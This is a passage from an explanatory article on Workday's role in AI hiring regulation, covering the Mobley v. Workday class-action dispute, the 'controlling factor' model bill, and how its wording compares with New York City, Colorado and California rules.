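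### The case since June 2026

Two days earlier, Lin had largely rejected another attempt by Workday to narrow the case. She allowed claims under California's discrimination law even for applicants who lived and sought work in other states, because Workday allegedly ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that Workday can be liable under this law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. If that holds, Workday cannot leave all legal responsibility with employers on the grounds that they control the settings.

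Lin also allowed a disability claim alleging that software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out for them. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools on its own applicants. She did so on procedural grounds, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claims, Law360 reported.

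On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would let them represent other applicants without each person signing up. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings.

Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The three disputed features were Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argued that they came from two companies, were trained on different data, and depended on each customer's settings. It also said that for most of the 15,000, there was no evidence that the AI had scored them.

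Its best point comes from the plaintiffs' own statements. They described applying to 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 (more than 80% of the total) that had not, and reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. This seriously weakens the assumption that a rejection through Workday was a rejection by its AI.

It doesn't show that the features are fair, though, because a tool could lower older applicants' chances by a third even if most applicants of every age were rejected. Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. That hurts the plaintiffs, who have to prove their case, but it doesn't show how older applicants fared.

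Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for March 9, 2027. She will examine the evidence more closely than she did in 2025, but to decide whether applicants can sue as a group, not whether Workday's tools discriminated against them.

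## What rules has Chandler Morse asked lawmakers to adopt?

Morse has asked for laws that focus on high-stakes uses of AI, require companies to assess their own tools, give developers and employers separate duties, and differ little from state to state. Workday's model bill would have applied only to tools meant to control a decision, and the company says its own hiring tools leave decisions to people. In 2026 Morse has put more emphasis on labor-market data, skills-based hiring and retraining.

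### The 2023 program

Workday's policy paper *Towards Trusted Innovation* (June 2023) recommends rules that become stricter as the possible harm grows, with most attention on "consequential decisions", such as who gets hired, promoted or fired, or who can get credit, health care or housing. In the 2026 Workday podcast, Morse said that Netflix does little harm if it recommends the wrong television series, but a mistake in a hiring process can do a lot.

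The paper also separates tools that replace a human decision from tools that inform one. Workday argues that a tool acting alone is riskier because it can make far more decisions than a person, much faster, and without a person's judgment. If an informed person uses the tool's output and makes the final decision, that person stays in control and is accountable for the decision.

Workday wanted lawmakers to require impact assessments for high-risk tools. The GDPR and several US state privacy laws already require such assessments, so many companies know how to do them, and they can be done before technical standards are ready. Developers and employers would each be responsible for what they control, the same division that Laufer later presented to state legislators. Workday also wanted federal agencies to require vendors that sell them high-risk AI to follow the NIST framework. Workday would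 have had a head start because it had helped develop the framework and was already adopting it.

Workday opposed any immediate requirement for outside audits. Auditors had no agreed criteria to test against and no binding professional standards, and the company warned that a premature requirement could reduce trust in AI. This concern was reasonable in 2023. The pymetrics and HireVue audits, for example, had differed greatly in depth. In the podcast, Morse gave the similar example of Europe delaying parts of its AI Act because the technical standards weren't ready.

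But the 2023 paper presented the objection as temporary, calling audits "promising in the medium- and long-term". Laufer's August 2024 slides still left audits out, as did Morse's 2026 list of policy principles. Workday hasn't explained in any of these documents what would make an audit requirement acceptable.

Morse presented the program to a Maryland legislative committee on October 25, 2023. He said he was having "active" discussions in at least five state capitals, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. He wanted states to agree on a common model "so that this regulatory strategy doesn't collapse under its own weight".

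The Maryland General Assembly's *Joint Committee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Biotechnology 2023 Interim* (2023) summarizes the labor panel's advice without attributing it to individual speakers. The first recommendation it lists is very close to Workday's. It calls for risk-based minimum standards that recognize different roles and use "tested accountability tools". The panel also suggested considering auditing for workplace surveillance and automated management. Five months later, no Maryland legislator had introduced a bill.

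### The model bill

In early 2024 The Record obtained a confidential draft of Workday's model bill and found that its central elements closely resembled bills in six states. Lawmakers had introduced the bills in New York and Washington on January 8, Connecticut and Rhode Island on February 7, Illinois on February 8, and California on February 15.

Workday's part in these bills varied. In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release for her bill quoted Morse as saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Connecticut state senator James Maroney said he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Washington state representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois.

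That denial could be true even though the wording matches, because legislators copy one another. Maroney ran a group of lawmakers from many states who wanted compatible AI laws, and Shavers had spoken to a California legislator about her bill. The main disputed phrase, "controlling factor", also predates the 2024 bills. BCLP's *2023 State-by-State Artificial Intelligence Legislation Snapshot* shows it in AB 331, a California bill from January 2023, and Workday praised AB 331 for the phrase in its policy paper. So it isn't clear who wrote the phrase first, or how many states took it directly from Workday.

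Critics have since named this kind of legislation after the company. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a guide from the union CWA, warns members about "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states. The guide takes its list from a 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and doesn't explain how closely each bill matched the model.

### One ranked list under three laws

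An example shows why the term "controlling factor" matters. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and a tool ranks their résumés. A recruiter reads the ranking, opens the top 20 résumés, leaves the other 180 unopened, and invites five people to interview.

The wording in The Record's article would cover a tool only if someone developed and marketed it to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision", or specifically modified it for that purpose. Because the test depends on the tool's intended purpose, a developer that sells its ranking as an aid to recruiters could argue that the law doesn't apply. It would probably succeed, even though the ranking determined which 180 people the recruiter never considered. California's version was slightly broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), described it as covering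 tools that were "a controlling factor", which allows for more than one.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit, and notice to candidates, for tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules, adopted in 2023, give three ways to meet that test:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
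3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The recruiter passed over 180 people because of the ranking alone, so the law probably applies. It might not apply if the recruiter read all 200 résumés. In that case, the law would still apply if the ranking counted for 40% of the decision and experience and a skills test for 30% each, but not if experience counted for 40% and the ranking for 30%. Few recruiters work out such percentages, so employers have a lot of room to decide that they are exempt.

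Workday's policy paper called the city's approach similar to California's because both focus on tools that outweigh or overrule people. The comparison is loose, because the city's test depends on how an employer uses the tool and compares the tool's output with every other criterion separately. The city also requires the kind of outside audit that the paper called premature.

Colorado's current law is the broadest of the three. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, and the law lists ranking and scoring as ways it can do so. Draft rules published in August would presume such influence when a decision-maker sees an applicant's ranking and the final decision agrees with it. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado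 Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top would trigger the presumption.

An employer could still rebut it. In August, the Colorado Department of Law was considering two standards for material influence, according to its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The first would exclude only trivial or incidental uses of AI. The second would also exclude a tool if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. The department's October draft adopted the second, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Under that draft, the law might not cover the tool if a recruiter had read all 200 résumés and kept notes, but the employer would find it much harder to show this if the recruiter had opened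 only 20.

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree. That is true, but the employer has records of what its recruiter read, which a rejected applicant lacks, so it makes sense to ask the employer for proof.

The dispute over Workday's phrase has continued in Colorado with different wording. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools are exempt when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

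### The critics and Workday's replies

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that "controlling factor" creates "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Companies are unlikely to admit that software controls their hiring, and without outside audits it is hard for anyone else to show that it does. Workday replied that lawmakers should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person remains in control and accountable.

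This reply works well if the recruiter reads all 200 résumés, but it is much weaker if the recruiter opens only 20, because the ranking has then eliminated 180 people without human judgment. Workday itself cited speed, volume and the lack of human judgment as its reasons for treating automated decisions as riskier.

Scherer's second objection was that companies would write their own impact assessments, which creates conflicts of interest. A Workday spokesperson called assessments a "tried and tested tool". They have long been used in privacy law, but that doesn't show that a company will look hard for discrimination in a product it sells. AB 331 would have required companies to send each assessment to California's Civil Rights Department within 60 days. This was only a partial check, because the department would have seen only the tests the company chose to run.

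Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the bills gave workers no right to sue. Applicants can already sue under discrimination laws, as Mobley has done, but the bills gave them no way to enforce the new duties, for instance when an employer never did its assessment. Workday pointed out that the California bill put the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department in charge of compliance.

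Critics doubted that state agencies would have the staff or expertise, and Colorado's budget gives that doubt some support. The state's 2026 law covers AI decisions in hiring, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, and only the attorney general can enforce its new duties. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

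The most serious objection may concern notice. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said an employer could claim its AI wasn't a controlling factor and then never tell applicants it had used AI. People who don't know a tool ranked them are unlikely to complain to an agency, so weak notice also weakens enforcement. The Record reported no direct reply from Workday on this point.

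In the 2026 podcast, Morse said he didn't know of anyone in his industry who used AI in hiring and kept it secret, and that telling applicants was "a classic business practice now". He said good employers explain how they use the AI and what data go into it, and he wants officials to consider such practices when they write rules. He gave no figures, and the companies that talk to Workday about AI governance are probably more open than average. If he is right, though, a duty to tell applicants about every ranking tool would put very little burden on employers, and there would be no need to limit it to tools that control the decision.

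### What became of the bills

In California, AB 331 failed in 2023. Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill, AB 2930, originally used the term "controlling factor", but by July its definition referred to "a substantial factor", according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). The new wording would have covered many more tools. The bill never became law.

California will instead begin applying new privacy regulations to automated decisions on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making. This resembles the distinction Workday wanted, but the regulations require more of the human reviewer, who must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter in the example probably meets that standard for the 20 résumés they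 opened, but probably not for the other 180.

Maroney's 2024 bill in Connecticut didn't become law either. The state later passed the CART Act, whose requirements began to take effect on October 1, 2026. One is that employers must disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required impact assessments and risk management programs, but it never took effect. Businesses called it unworkable, and legislators delayed it from February to June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued with the support of the US Department of Justice, and in April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. Lawmakers replaced the law in May, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Bias Audit Law With New Transparency Framework* describes. The new law is due to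 take effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Under the new law, employers must tell applicants that they use a covered tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, they must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The August draft rules would also make employers disclose the score if a score led to the rejection. Developers have to give employers information about a tool's intended uses, training data and limitations.

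Morse got some of what he had asked for. The law sets different duties for different roles, requires no outside audit, and creates no new right to sue. But it covers tools that only inform a decision, and it dropped the impact assessments that Workday had promoted for years.

The law also requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the employer when an applicant wins a discrimination case under state law, which could matter a great deal to vendors. A developer is responsible only if the employer used the tool as intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other.

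Neither Workday's 2023 paper nor Morse's 2026 podcast takes a position on whether Congress should override state AI laws altogether, as some companies want. Morse said AI rules in different places don't have to be alike if they "can interact". A federal law or similar state laws could achieve this, and either would suit a company that sells the same software nationwide.

### Labor data, skills and retraining

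Skills and labor-market data came last in the 2023 policy paper but took up much more of the 2026 podcast. Morse said policymakers still care about AI safeguards but now also want to know what AI will do to jobs. He thinks nobody can predict this exactly, so governments should help workers and employers adapt instead of playing "whack a mole" with individual problems. Workday is still part of the debate over AI safeguards through its membership in BSA, a software trade group that gave testimony on high-risk AI in April 2026.

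In his newer agenda, Morse first asks for better labor-market data. He complained that official US figures on hiring and skills can be six months old. Workday drafted a federal "labor data act", and Morse said members of Congress had introduced parts of it. The company is also working with Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Roger Marshall, a Republican, on a bill to help states collect and report such data.

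The second part is hiring by skills. Morse said about half of US state governments have removed degree requirements from their own job postings, but many don't know how to choose among applicants without them. Workday's model "skills act" contains ideas for hiring by skills across a state. Morse said he was having productive talks in North Carolina, Georgia, Virginia, Texas, Connecticut, California and Washington.

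Morse wants governments to give employers a financial reason to retrain their staff. Workday has regularly endorsed federal bills that would do this through tax incentives. He argues that employers are closest to knowing which skills they need.

There is a good case for much of this. Degree requirements can exclude some groups far more than others, as Duke Power's diploma rule did, and workers can't choose training sensibly if the data are out of date. Workday would also benefit, because it sells software that suggests skills, career paths and training. Morse said people can use its tools to find out what to study.

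The skills agenda also bears on the dispute over hiring tools. Employers that stop filtering by degree still have to sort their applicants, and Workday's 2023 paper calls AI "essential" to sorting them by skills on a large scale. Workday's Candidate Skills Match already grades applicants by their skills. If states adopt Morse's skills bill, more employers will probably use such tools, and outside testing for bias will matter more.
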